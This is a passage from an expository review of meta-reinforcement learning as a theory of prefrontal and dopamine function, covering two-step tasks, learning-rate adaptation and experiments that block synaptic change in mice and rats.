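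This learner predicted 87% of people's choices correctly, compared with 85% for a delta rule with one learning rate per person and 86% for one with a separate rate in each phase. Behrens and colleagues report that it also gave the observed choices a higher probability overall, even though they had fitted the other models' learning rates to the data.

The task of Behrens and colleagues can't easily separate this account from meta-RL, because a network trained on a family of changing tasks should come to behave like the Bayesian learner for that family, as the coin-flip derivation implies. The difference is that the hand-built learner starts with a dedicated estimate of volatility, whereas a meta-RL network acquires whatever was useful in its past tasks.

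A task with a different regularity could distinguish meta-RL from volatility estimation. Suppose the better option switches every 25 trials. Someone who only estimates volatility would still need a few surprising outcomes to notice each switch, but a learner with long experience of such tasks could change its choice on trial 26, before any surprise. If people given that experience learned to anticipate the switch, a volatility estimate alone could not explain it. A theorist could add a built-in timer, but would then need another mechanism for the next regularity. Meta-RL's main attraction is that it explains many such adaptations with one process. But its predictions depend on the training tasks, and although researchers choose these for a network, they can only guess what they were for a person.

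People's mistakes might also help show whether they use a built-in estimator or a learned one. According to *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, people adjust properly to volatility but not to noise, the random scatter of outcomes around a stable average, which they often mistake for real change. An imprecise built-in estimator could make this mistake, and so could a learner with little practice in telling noise from change. If the second explanation is right, suitable practice should reduce the mistake.

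Another rival account attributes fast adaptation to changes in the synapses. Neuroscience News' *Brain Sets Unique Learning Rate for Everything We Do* describes a model in which rewards alter how readily each synapse changes. The model's learning rates vary over time and between options, and the choices of non-human primates confirmed key predictions. Fast adaptation in this model requires synapses to change during the task, whereas in meta-RL it requires only neural activity. Meta-RL therefore predicts that blocking synaptic change during the task should leave fast adaptation intact, and researchers have since tested this in rodents.

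### Two time scales in people

Behrens and colleagues kept people in each phase for a long time, so their experiment can't distinguish a learning rate that people adjust on the spot from one they have learned to use in a particular place. Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2026), in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, designed a game to separate the two. Participants fished for crabs at six locations around an island. On each visit, the crabs' hidden centre stayed fixed until the boat left. The participant dropped a cage, saw where crabs emerged, and could then move the cage. The learning rate is the distance the participant moved the cage divided by the distance by which it had missed.

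The best rate for the first move depends on two kinds of spread: how far the centre varies between visits (standard deviation σₚ) and how far the crabs scatter around it (σₛ). It is

α = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₛ²).

At two "low noise" locations, σₚ was three times σₛ, so the best first learning rate was 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the crabs emerged 20 steps to the right, the participant should move the cage 18 steps. At two "high noise" locations, σₛ was three times σₚ, so the best first rate was 0.1 and the participant should move the cage only two steps. At the remaining two locations, the best first rate was 0.5.

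People always had to make their first drop in the middle of the screen, and the total spread of the first crabs was the same at low- and high-noise locations. People therefore couldn't tell from the first error which kind of location they were at. If they moved further at the low-noise locations after that error, they must have remembered something from earlier visits.

People can learn to allow for noise when they return to recognisable places. In the first experiment, 50 people made 60 visits each, and their first learning rates were higher at low-noise than at high-noise locations. The difference seemed to appear only in the second half, though the change between halves was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 53 people and twice as many visits gave clearer results. The first learning rates differed between all three kinds of location, and the differences grew over the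 session.

Learning rates also fell within each visit, as they should when people learn more about where the centre is. But they levelled off at around 0.3, whereas the optimal rate would have kept falling towards zero. The model that fitted best started each visit with a rate learned for that location, then raised or lowered it according to the size of recent errors. It fitted better than a model that adjusted the rate in the statistically optimal way, so people's fast adjustments were useful but not optimal.

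In the second experiment, Simoens and colleagues scanned participants' brains during the game and examined activity when the location appeared, before the participant dropped a cage. In the central orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, activity patterns increasingly grouped locations by the learning rate they called for. The patterns did not increasingly reflect where the locations were on the island, so geography alone doesn't explain the change.

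The region may represent something other than the learning rate. A reviewer pointed out that the learning rate varied together with the statistics of the crabs, so the patterns could reflect either. In their reply, Simoens and colleagues reported that how clearly a person's brain activity distinguished the locations did not predict that person's learning rates or accuracy, but they considered the sample too small for this test to be informative.

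Simoens and colleagues think that fast learning probably happens in neural activity and slow learning in synapses, as in meta-RL, but they caution that their study can't show where either happens. Brain scans of this kind don't measure synaptic change. People's "slow" learning also took only 60 to 120 visits, whereas the simulated network's weights changed gradually over 40,000 episodes. The slow learning in people could itself come from a fast learner shaped by years of earlier experience, or from a memory that stores what worked at each location.

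## The two-step task: planning behaviour from model-free training

A learner that adjusts its learning rate can still be model-free, meaning that it chooses actions by their stored values and doesn't use knowledge of where they lead. In their 2018 paper, Wang and Kurth-Nelson also made the stronger claim that model-free training can produce a learner that behaves as if it were model-based. They tested this on the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to distinguish model-free from model-based learning.

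### The telling trial

In the 2018 version, each trial begins with a choice between left and right. Left leads to state A 80% of the time and to state B otherwise, while right leads to B 80% of the time and to A otherwise. The 80% transitions are called "common" and the 20% transitions "uncommon". One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and on every trial there is a 2.5% chance that these reward probabilities swap. An agent should work out which state is currently better and choose the action that usually leads there. If B is better, choosing right earns an average of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 rewards per trial, and choosing left earns 0.26.

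Trials in which an uncommon transition leads to a reward are especially informative. Suppose an agent whose value estimates are all 0.5 and whose learning rate is 0.4 chooses left, lands in B and gets a reward of 1. A simple model-free learner credits the action it took, so the value of left rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. The value of right stays at 0.5, so the learner tends to choose left again.

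A model-based learner credits the state where it found the reward. The value of B rises to 0.7 and that of A stays at 0.5. It then works out the value of each action from where that action leads:

left: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54

right: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66

It therefore tends to switch to right. The two learners also choose differently after an uncommon transition leads to no reward.

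| Transition and outcome | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common, reward | repeats | repeats |
| Common, no reward | switches | switches |
| Uncommon, reward | repeats | switches |
| Uncommon, no reward | switches | repeats |

The original task, designed for people, is less predictable. Common transitions occur 70% of the time, each second state offers a further choice, and the reward probabilities drift between 25% and 75%. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) reports simulations in which planning brought almost no benefit on this task. A model-based learner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and a model-free one on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. In a simplified version much like the one in the 2018 paper, the model-based learner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free one on 59.4%. The simplified version therefore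 gives an animal, or a network trained on reward, much more reason to use the transitions.

### Model-based choices with frozen weights

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their network on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, using the same model-free procedure as before. They then froze its weights and tested it on 300 more episodes. After a reward, the network tended to repeat its choice if the transition had been common and to switch if it had been uncommon. Eight networks with different random starting points all showed this model-based pattern, as did rats in an earlier experiment.

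The researchers also examined the network's reward prediction errors. Daw and colleagues had scanned people's brains during the original task and found that activity in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine, tracked the errors of a model-based algorithm. This is one of the findings that don't fit the standard, model-free account of dopamine.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson ran a model-based and a model-free algorithm on the same trials as the network. The model-based algorithm's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 0.89). The two algorithms' errors partly resemble each other, so the researchers removed the part of the model-free errors that the model-based errors could predict. The remainder accounted for practically none of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷). These figures come from one of the eight networks.

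Model-free training can produce model-based behaviour because "model-free" describes only how training changes the weights. Training favours whatever behaviour earns more reward, and in this task that behaviour has to take the transitions into account. The network's prediction errors also reflect the transitions because the network calculates them from its own value estimates, which depend on the information about the task held in its activity. However, the network's behaviour was purely model-based, whereas the participants in the 2011 study behaved partly like model-free learners.

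### Planning or keeping track

Akam and colleagues had shown three years earlier that a learner can produce the model-based pattern without planning. They define model-based choice as predicting where each action will lead and evaluating the result. Two other strategies produce similar choices.

One is a fixed rule in which the last outcome serves as a cue. The animal chooses right after a reward in B and left after no reward in B, and does the opposite for A. It could learn this rule as a habit, much as it learns to press a lever when a light comes on.

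The other strategy is to track the task's hidden state, which here means whether A or B is currently better. Suppose a learner thinks A and B are equally likely to be better and then gets a reward in B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is better rises to 0.9, or 0.88 after allowing for a possible swap before the next trial. The learner then follows a fixed rule of choosing right if B is probably better and left otherwise. Only its belief changes from trial to trial, and it never has to consider where each choice leads. In the simulations by Akam and colleagues, this learner earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar.

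A purely model-free learner can also look model-based in the simplified task. When its stored values strongly favour one action, that action is usually the correct one, and the learner is likely to repeat it whatever happens next. Correct choices also produce more rewarded common transitions and more unrewarded uncommon ones. A planner would repeat its choice after these same trials, so the learner's existing preference can look like planning in a simple count of repeated choices. Akam and colleagues confirmed that the problem disappears when the analysis also accounts for whether each choice was correct.

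Besides the simple count, Wang and Kurth-Nelson measured how the outcomes of several earlier trials affected each choice. This analysis excludes the rule based on the last outcome, because that rule ignores everything earlier. It also counts against the ordinary model-free learner, for which an earlier reward favours the same action whichever transition preceded it. But it doesn't exclude hidden-state tracking, in which the influence of past trials fades gradually, as it does in planning.

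The match in prediction errors also leaves open whether the network looked ahead. The model-based algorithm that the researchers used for comparison tracked which state was better and updated its belief after every outcome, so the match shows only that the network's expectations reflected the hidden state. And because the transition probabilities stayed the same throughout training, the network could build them into a fixed rule without representing them separately.

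Ji-An and Mattar tried to identify the strategy directly in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (2022). They trained recurrent networks on a two-step task and compared the networks' choice probabilities, trial by trial, with those of several kinds of learner. The model-based and hidden-state learners fitted best overall, but only the hidden-state learner's predictions were consistent with the networks' probabilities on individual trials. With more training, the networks' activity moved closer to the hidden-state solution. We would expect this from the earlier argument about belief states.

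Experimenters can make the simple rule fail by occasionally reversing the transitions, as in the mouse task described in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021). If left starts leading mostly to B, choosing right after a reward in B becomes a mistake, while a planner can learn the new transitions and adapt. But a network trained on many such reversals could track two hidden facts, which state is better and which action leads there, and learn the best action for each of the four combinations. Success on this task would therefore show that the network isn't using the simple rule, but wouldn't prove that it plans.

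### Dopamine and inferred value

Tracking a hidden state also helps explain an older finding about dopamine. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, a target appeared on the left or right of a screen and a monkey had to look at it. Only one side gave juice, and the rewarded side switched now and then without warning. After a monkey discovered that one target's reward had changed, its dopamine neurons immediately responded differently to the other target, before the monkey had seen that target's new outcome.

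Suppose the right target has been giving a reward of 1 and the left nothing. Before either appears, the expected reward is 0.5, so when the right target appears, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The monkey then finds that the left target gives juice. If it infers that the right one no longer does, the error when the right target next appears is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A learner that stores a separate value for each target would still produce an error of 0.5 until it had tried the right target again.

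Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their network on 100,000 short episodes of this task and found that its prediction errors reversed in the same way. Its activity formed two clusters, one for each target that could be rewarded, and moved abruptly from one to the other after a swap. This supports the idea that a dopamine signal can look model-based because the expectations used to compute it come from the prefrontal network.

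But the match is imperfect. The monkeys' dopamine response changed less for a target whose value they had inferred than for one whose value they had experienced, and the network showed no such difference. Recordings from the lateral habenula, a structure that influences dopamine neurons, matched the simulation more closely, but they came from other animals.

### Dopamine as an input

In the theory's basic form, dopamine changes synapses, while other signals, such as the taste of juice, carry information about rewards to the prefrontal network. Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed a variant in which dopamine also supplies the prediction error to the network as an input, which immediately affects the network's activity. When they replaced the reward input with the prediction error, the network behaved similarly on all the earlier tasks.

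They used this variant to reinterpret an experiment by Stopper and colleagues. Rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that gave a large reward either 50% or 12.5% of the time. The rats came to choose a lever less when the experimenters blocked dopamine as it delivered food, and chose the risky lever more when the experimenters triggered dopamine after it had failed to deliver. On the standard view, the artificial signal changes the synapses that determine the rats' choices.

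In the simulation, the safe arm gave 1 point and the risky arm gave 4 with the same two probabilities, for an average of either 2 points or 0.5. The network had separate parts for estimating value and for choosing, and only the choosing part received the prediction error. The researchers subtracted 4 from the error after a risky win, subtracted 1 after a safe choice, or added 1 after a risky loss. The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats', although its weights were frozen.

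This shows that the behaviour could arise without synaptic change. Whether it arose that way in the rats remains open, because the standard account predicts the same shifts. Telling the two accounts apart requires a task for which they make different predictions.

### Changing dopamine without changing choices

The two-step task separates the action from the reward. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) measured and manipulated dopamine in mice performing the task. A mouse poked its nose into a left or right port, and then one of two reward ports, up or down, lit up. Each choice led to its usual reward port on 80% of trials and to the other on 20%. In some blocks, one reward port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, while in other blocks both gave it 50% of the time.

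Eighteen mice completed 181,323 trials. After a rewarded trial, they tended to repeat their choice if the transition had been common and to switch if it had been uncommon. After an unrewarded trial, they were about equally likely to repeat their choice after either transition, although a missing reward was just as informative as a reward. When the researchers allowed for this asymmetry, both a planner and a hidden-state learner fitted the choices, and behaviour alone couldn't distinguish between them.

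Dopamine could distinguish the two learners because they update values differently. The planner in this comparison learns the value of each port separately, so a reward at the up port doesn't change its estimate for the down port. A hidden-state learner uses the fact that one port tends to be good when the other is bad. If it initially gives each port an equal chance of being the 80% one, a reward at the up port raises the expected chance of reward there from 0.5 to 0.68 and lowers it at the down port from 0.5 to 0.32.

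The researchers recorded dopamine neuron activity in the midbrain and in two parts of the striatum. The dopamine response was lower when a mouse had just received a reward at one port and the other port lit up on the next trial, as it would be in a hidden-state learner. In the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, a higher port value increased the response when the port lit up and reduced it when the outcome arrived. This is the pattern of a prediction error, because the port's value is first a gain and then something the mouse already expected. Dopamine also varied with movement and with the recent rate of reward.

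In other mice, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used light to excite dopamine neurons on a quarter of trials. Stimulation just after the left-or-right choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice, but stimulation at the outcome, when natural dopamine responses are largest, did not detectably change the next choice. The data were about 21 times as probable if stimulation at the outcome had no effect on the next choice as if it acted like a reward (a Bayes factor of 0.048). The stimulation did affect the mice in other ways, because these seven mice would also poke a port just to receive it, and they started the next trial sooner when it came at the outcome.

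Inhibiting dopamine neurons did not alter the effect of outcomes on choices either. The evidence favoured no effect by about 16 to 1 (a Bayes factor of 0.062). The same inhibition did make mice less likely to repeat the action they had just taken in a simpler task. In the two-step task, then, water strongly influenced the mice's next choice, but apparently not through the dopamine response to it.

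### A cortex trained by prediction

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues explain these results with a two-part network. A recurrent part represents the prefrontal cortex and learns to predict the next observation from past observations and actions. A second part, without recurrent connections, represents the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that include the striatum. It receives the current observation and the recurrent part's activity, and uses reward prediction errors to learn values and actions.

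To predict whether a port will give water, the cortical part has to store where water appeared recently. After training, its activity tracked the hidden state even while the simulated mouse was choosing between left and right, when the next observation didn't depend on that state. The basal ganglia part learned which choice to make for each pattern of cortical activity. Both parts then adapted to new blocks with their weights frozen.

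The model also explains why the timing of the stimulation mattered. The researchers treated a burst of dopamine as a weight change that strengthens the latest action in the situation where it occurred. A burst after the left-or-right choice makes the same choice more likely next time. At the outcome, the latest action is poking the lit reward port, so a burst strengthens that response and has no effect on the next left-or-right choice.

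The first version of the model did not reproduce the mice's weak response to missing rewards. The model did so after the researchers changed the cortical input to carry information only on rewarded steps. Because they chose that input to produce this response, the match is weaker evidence for the model than its account of the stimulation.

### Which parts of the 2018 theory survive

The division between fast learning in activity and slow learning in weights still holds, and the 2024 model keeps it. The null results fit this division well, because in the basic 2018 theory a trained animal doesn't need dopamine-driven weight changes to adjust its next choice. But they show only that dopamine at the outcome was unnecessary. Some other kind of synaptic change could still have carried the information from one trial to the next.

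The proposal that dopamine signals use expectations inferred by another network also remains plausible, and the recordings from mice strengthen it. The variant with dopamine as an input fits the evidence much less well. If prefrontal activity learned about rewards from dopamine, a dopamine burst at the up port should have pushed mice towards the choice that usually leads there. A trained network might give dopamine little weight because water and the sounds that signal it are so reliable, but dopamine would then contribute little to fast learning in this task.

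The results from Stopper and colleagues no longer favour the variant either. Their rats pressed a lever and learned the outcome without choosing a port in between, so dopamine could strengthen or weaken the lever press directly through synapses. The same explanation covers the effects Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found when they changed dopamine soon after an action.

It is still unclear what trains the cortex. In the 2018 theory, reward trains it through dopamine, while in the 2024 model, errors in predicting observations train it. The newer model shows that prediction is sufficient, and Kuo and colleagues' networks, described earlier, also formed better belief states when they learned to predict. But these are simulations, and manipulating dopamine in mice that have already learned the task can't show how their cortex learned it.

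Wang and Kurth-Nelson predicted that interfering with brief dopamine signals during initial training should prevent or impair the development of model-based behaviour. The mouse experiments don't test this, because the manipulations came after four to six weeks of training. Even a positive result would not decide between the two models, because behaviour would also suffer in the 2024 model, where the basal ganglia need dopamine to learn what to do with the cortex's information. Researchers would also need to record from the cortex. If the cortex learned to track the hidden state despite the missing dopamine signals, that would favour training by prediction.

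In the 2018 paper, Wang and Kurth-Nelson also predicted that damaging or inactivating the prefrontal cortex, or the parts of the striatum connected to it, should eliminate model-based dopamine signals. Researchers have partly tested this in the orbitofrontal cortex. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) reanalyses experiments in which rats had damage to this region on the same side as the recorded neurons. Dopamine neurons no longer reduced their firing when an expected reward failed to arrive, and they responded more weakly but more persistently to unexpected rewards. A model that confused the left and right reward wells explained this best, which suggests that the region helps distinguish similar situations. However, Wang and Kurth-Nelson had cited a 2011 study of such damage when they made their prediction, so these results are not a new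 test of it.

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports a newer experiment that temporarily inhibited the lateral orbitofrontal cortex in eight rats and compared them with six controls. Inhibition selectively affected the nucleus accumbens dopamine signals that depended on inference. This supports the prediction for one prefrontal region, though it shows only an effect on these signals, not their elimination.

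In the same experiment, dopamine also tracked errors when rats learned that one cue followed another, though neither cue had any value. If dopamine signals errors in predictions of this kind, it could help train a predictive cortex, and learning from dopamine would differ less from learning by prediction than either model implies.

### Choosing what to think about

The two-step networks probably don't look ahead, but meta-RL can produce agents that do. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) gave a recurrent network mental actions as well as physical ones. A mental action sends a query to a separate module, such as a memory or a model of the world, without changing the outside world. The module's output becomes part of the network's next input. Each query carries a penalty, so training to maximise reward also teaches the network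 which queries are worth making and when to stop. As in the other experiments, the network's weights were frozen for testing.

The simplest task was a choice between two or three snacks. Each query returned a noisy estimate of one snack's value, and switching to another snack carried an extra penalty. The researchers compared the network's queries with the eye movements of people making similar choices. Both people and the network tended to turn to snacks they had examined less. With three snacks, both also examined the worst one less over time, which is sensible because more information about it is unlikely to change the decision.

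Chen and colleagues then compared the network with recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between two pictures. The monkeys' neural activity alternated between representing the value of one option and the value of the other, as if they were considering each in turn. The network's activity did the same, and both alternated more before wrong choices than before correct ones. In a second set of recordings, when the monkey looked at the second option, the pattern representing the first option's value moved to a new direction, and the second option's value took up roughly the old one. The network developed a similar arrangement without being designed to.

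A harder task required planning. People had 15 seconds to find a rewarding route through a branching graph, and could see the reward at a location only while looking at it. Both people and the network concentrated on locations near the start, and they preferred to explore further along routes that had already yielded more reward. People also looked back to the previous location more often than chance, while the network did not.

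The network had considerable help with planning. It had to finish planning before it moved, and it could query a location only after querying the one leading to it, so it could only search forward. The network itself learned which branches to examine and how far to follow them. Eye movements are also an imperfect measure of thought here, because people had to look at a location to find out its reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the pattern of looking would be hard to explain unless people were also adding up rewards along each route.

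The last task did not display the information. People had learned a loop of nine objects and had to decide whether to accept an offer whose value depended on the objects between a starting point and a stopping point. Their brain activity suggested that they stepped through the loop in their heads. The network also stepped through the loop, querying the next object 97% of the time, and its activity showed a similar sequence.

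The researchers withheld the rules for rewards and stopping from the network's input, because with them it could have memorised the right decision for each combination and skipped the simulation. The two-step task allowed the same kind of shortcut, since its fixed transitions let a network learn a rule for each belief. Training on reward doesn't favour planning as such, so whether a network learns to plan depends on whether its tasks allow a simpler solution.

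## Blocking synaptic change in mice: are slow and fast learning separate in the brain?

Mice in the two-step task could adjust their next choice without a dopamine response to the outcome, but some other synaptic change may still have carried the information. Other researchers have blocked synaptic change itself, which is the closest an animal experiment comes to freezing a network's weights.

### Which result would tell the accounts apart

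Recordings of brain activity fit more than one account of fast learning. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* (2022) presents two models based on the same recordings of cortical signals to the nucleus accumbens. In one, dopamine changes synapses there after every trial. In the other, synapses change slowly while the animal learns the task and then stay fixed, and dopamine only alters the activity of recurrent networks. It is unclear whether synapses in the accumbens can change fast enough for the first model to work.

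Interventions can separate these accounts, because they make different predictions:

| Intervention | If fast learning happens in activity | If fast learning happens in synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Block synaptic change during training | The animal acquires the strategy more slowly | The animal acquires the strategy more slowly |
| Block synaptic change in an expert | No effect | The expert adapts poorly |
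| Silence the area in an expert | The expert adapts poorly | The expert adapts poorly |

Only blocking synaptic change in expert mice distinguishes the accounts, but finding no effect would mean little without the other two results. Slower acquisition under the same blocker shows that the blocker works, and a deficit after silencing the brain area shows that expert mice still use it.

### A light-activated blocker in the orbitofrontal cortex

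In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) carried out all three interventions in mice. A mouse licked a left or right spout for water. On each trial, the apparatus loaded one spout with 60% probability and the other with 10%, or with 52.5% and 17.5%. The richer side changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Water stayed in a spout until the mouse collected it, as in the monkeys' task with two targets. Fast learning here means following recent rewards to the richer side within a session, and slow learning means getting better at this over weeks.

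To block synaptic change, the researchers gave neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex a gene for a light-activated protein. Under blue light, the protein inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen synapses. The protein does not affect synapses that are already strengthened. In slices of brain tissue, stimulation normally enlarged the tiny spines on which synapses sit, but not when the light was on.

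Five mice had the protein and five littermates did not. For 30 sessions, both groups received light in the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice. The groups performed similarly for the first five sessions. After that, the mice with the protein chose the richer side less often than the controls and relied less on recent rewards. The mice with the protein still improved, but more slowly, so the block may have been incomplete or other areas may have learned part of the strategy.

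The published p-values for this difference are tiny, but they may make the evidence look stronger than it is. The methods section describes a statistical model that allows for differences between days but not between mice, while a figure legend describes one that allows for differences between mice. If the methods section is right, the analysis treats repeated sessions with the same mouse as independent evidence.

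Another five mice with the protein first became experts without the blocking light. The researchers then blocked plasticity on alternate days, for ten sessions with the light and ten without. They detected no change in the mice's performance or in their use of past rewards. The experts had to keep learning because the richer side kept changing, so this result goes further than the fact that people often keep a practised skill when they can't learn new ones. With only five mice, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

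Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex did impair expert mice. In six mice, the researchers used light to excite inhibitory neurons there on about 13% of trials, from shortly after one choice until the next. On those trials, past rewards had almost no influence on the mice's choices, and the mice fell back on a preference for one side. The same light had no significant effect on mice without the light-sensitive protein that this method requires.

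The silencing result rules out one alternative explanation, that the orbitofrontal cortex helps mice acquire a strategy but not use it. Expert mice still needed the area. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (2017) describes a system in which one network chooses actions and another estimates value. Training depends heavily on the value network, but the trained system can perform the task without it. A brain area with the same role would matter for acquiring a strategy even if it did no fast learning of its own.

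The orbitofrontal cortex's exact contribution to expert behaviour is less certain. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) argue in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* that the area's value signals support learning. But Hattori and colleagues found that silencing the area only in the two seconds or so before a choice also weakened the influence of past rewards. This suggests that the area helps mice use values as well as update them.

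The mice also recovered surprisingly quickly. Their use of past rewards had largely returned on the trials after silencing, whereas a network with fixed weights that lost its hidden state would have to find out again which side had been giving rewards. Either the silencing left enough activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to preserve the memory, or the brain also kept a record elsewhere. Hattori and colleagues think that other areas help to maintain values.

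### How the mice differed from the networks

Hattori and colleagues trained five recurrent networks on the same task. Each had 100 simple units without the gates of an LSTM, which are more elaborate than anything in neurons. Training ran for 300 sessions of 500 trials, and the weights changed only at the end of each session. The researchers chose this schedule because a network that updates its weights on every trial can learn to follow rewards through those updates instead of through its recurrent activity. The schedule therefore partly built in the separation between fast and slow learning.

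The networks and mice also learned different strategies. As with the monkeys' targets, the poorer spout eventually becomes the better choice if the animal keeps ignoring it. In this task, that can take as few as three trials. The networks learned to exploit this by tending to switch sides regardless of reward. The mice did not learn to do this, although about two weeks of earlier training had rewarded them only for alternating. They mostly learned to choose the side with the higher loading probability.

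To compare neural activity in mice and networks, the researchers followed groups of orbitofrontal neurons in seven mice over weeks of training. In both mice and networks, the patterns of activity that represented value changed a lot at first and then settled, and so did the way the mice and networks used past rewards. The signal for the value of the last choice also grew clearer in both. But the signal for the difference in value between left and right grew clearer only in the networks, even though this difference should drive the choice. The mice therefore resemble the networks more in how learning is split between slow and fast processes than in the resulting strategy.

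### Fast but forgetful learning in the amygdala

Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, tested the same division in the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn what cues predict. On each trial, mice smelled one of two odours. Sweetened water followed one odour and nothing followed the other. The researchers measured the value mice gave an odour by how much they licked while smelling it. In the stable task, the same odour always led to water. In the changing task, the odours swapped roles halfway through each 200-trial session, and the next session began with the arrangement that had ended the previous one.

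After 12 days of reversals, the mice adapted much faster. The time constant (the number of trials an exponential curve takes to complete about 63% of its change) fell from 80.5 to 2.4 for increases in licking, and from 52.3 to 8.1 for decreases. The figures for increases overstate the improvement, because the starting value comes from mice on their first day, which were still learning what the task was. The figures for decreases are a fairer comparison, because the starting value comes from mice facing their first reversal, and they still show learning more than six times as fast.

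Mice that were expert at the changing task also forgot quickly. They could tell the two odours apart at the end of a session, but after a one-day break they licked for both on the first trials. Even a five-minute pause within a session erased the difference in their licking. Mice in the stable task still remembered which odour led to water after eight days. In a combined version with two stable odours and one that changed, mice forgot only the changing odour's value overnight, so they weren't forgetful in general.

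We would expect rapid forgetting if activity holds the memory, but rapid forgetting doesn't prove that it does. Even a mouse that remembered the last session perfectly might lick for both odours after a long gap, because many past reversals give it reason to doubt that the old arrangement still holds, and it loses little by licking for both.

The mice had also learned how the odours were related. After a reversal, the researchers presented only one odour for 5 to 20 trials and then tested the other. Expert mice changed their response to the second odour before experiencing its new outcome, while mice going through their first reversal did not. The researchers also trained separate groups on odours whose values moved in opposite directions, moved together or were unrelated. When one odour stopped leading to water, mice trained on opposite values licked more for the other odour, those trained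 on matching values licked less, and those trained on unrelated values barely changed. Like the networks trained on arms whose payout probabilities sum to one, the mice interpreted new evidence according to the relationships they had learned in training.

To block synaptic change, Lee and colleagues injected the drug KN-93, which also inhibits CaMKII, into the amygdala an hour before a session. In other mice, they used light to silence the amygdala on 15% of trials, either during the odour or in the interval before it.

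| Intervention in the amygdala | Stable task | Changing task, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking synaptic change | Impaired learning on the first day | No detectable effect |
| Silencing during the odour | Impaired | Impaired |
| Silencing between trials | No detectable effect | Impaired |

Silencing activity between trials gives the most specific evidence. It should damage an odour's stored value if activity stores that value, but matter little if synapses do, because the mouse can then recover the value when the odour arrives. The difference between the two tasks fits these predictions well. Some amygdala neurons also fired differently between trials depending on which arrangement was in force, and their activity predicted how much the mouse would lick for the changing odour.

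In the drug experiment, the researchers blocked synaptic change on the first day of the stable task, when mice were learning a particular odour's value, and again after the mice had become experts at reversals. They didn't block it during the 12 days in which the mice learned to reverse quickly, which leaves an important gap. The experiment shows that fast updating in experts doesn't need this kind of plasticity in the amygdala, but it doesn't show that plasticity there produces the ability to update quickly. Hattori and colleagues did test that step in the orbitofrontal cortex.

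### A network whose weights never freeze

In most of the simulations so far, the experimenter decided when the weights could change. A brain has no such schedule, and its synapses can change while it is using what it has learned. To model this, Lee and colleagues trained networks of 20 recurrent units whose weights changed at every time step, including during the task.

The networks learned from reward prediction errors, and the training procedure computed each weight change from a sliding window of recent inputs. At first, the networks adapted slowly to each reversal. After enough reversals, they abruptly began to adapt much faster.

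The researchers then set the learning rate to zero to test whether the network could learn without changing its weights. A new network could not learn the stable task, but a network with long experience of reversals still adapted to them. Its activity between trials had come to indicate which odour currently led to water. When the researchers lengthened the interval between trials, this activity drifted and the network's values for the two odours became harder to tell apart, much as the mice forgot after a pause.

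This is a better model of an animal than a network whose weights someone has to freeze. It shows that fast learning in activity can take over even when synapses can still change. But the researchers excluded networks that still made large errors at the end of training, so the result applies to the ones that solved the task.

The takeover also depended on the length of the window. The example network never sped up with a window of 90 time steps, or about 12 trials. It did speed up with 360 steps, about one 50-trial block, and with 720. But with 720 steps it had more trouble with reversals before it sped up, because the window covered more than one arrangement at a time. A short window probably favours weight changes because training can't give early activity credit for a benefit that comes many trials later. Lee and colleagues suggest that brain areas might differ in their effective windows,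 and so in how much they rely on synaptic change or on activity.

### Watching the learning rule change

The experiments with the two blockers don't show how prefrontal activity changes as an animal acquires a new way of learning. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats during this process. The rats ran through a maze with three patches, each with two ports that gave rewards with probabilities of 20%, 50% or 80%. They first learned to find the best patch. The researchers then added a new rule, under which the chance of reward at a patch's ports fell as a rat went back and forth between them and recovered only when the rat moved to another patch.

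On the first day with this rule, the rats tended to stay in a patch until it stopped giving rewards. By days five to seven, they often left a good patch early, visited a poorer one briefly and then returned. They often returned even just after getting a reward in the poorer patch, which a learner that only averages recent rewards would be unlikely to do. The researchers fitted a model to the choices to estimate the factor by which the rats expected rewards to shrink. The estimate fell from about 1, meaning no depletion, to near the true value of 0.8.

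Prefrontal activity changed in a matching way. The researchers used it to estimate how attractive leaving the current patch was to the rat. Early on, a reward lowered this estimate, as expected if the rat was learning that recent rewards would continue. Later, the estimate rose after the first visit to a new patch even if the rat had received a reward there. In three of the four rats, it also began to drop more sharply when the rat entered a new patch, before the rat knew whether that visit would bring a reward. The strength of value signals in individual neurons stayed about the same on average, so the main change was in how the neurons' activity evolved as a group.

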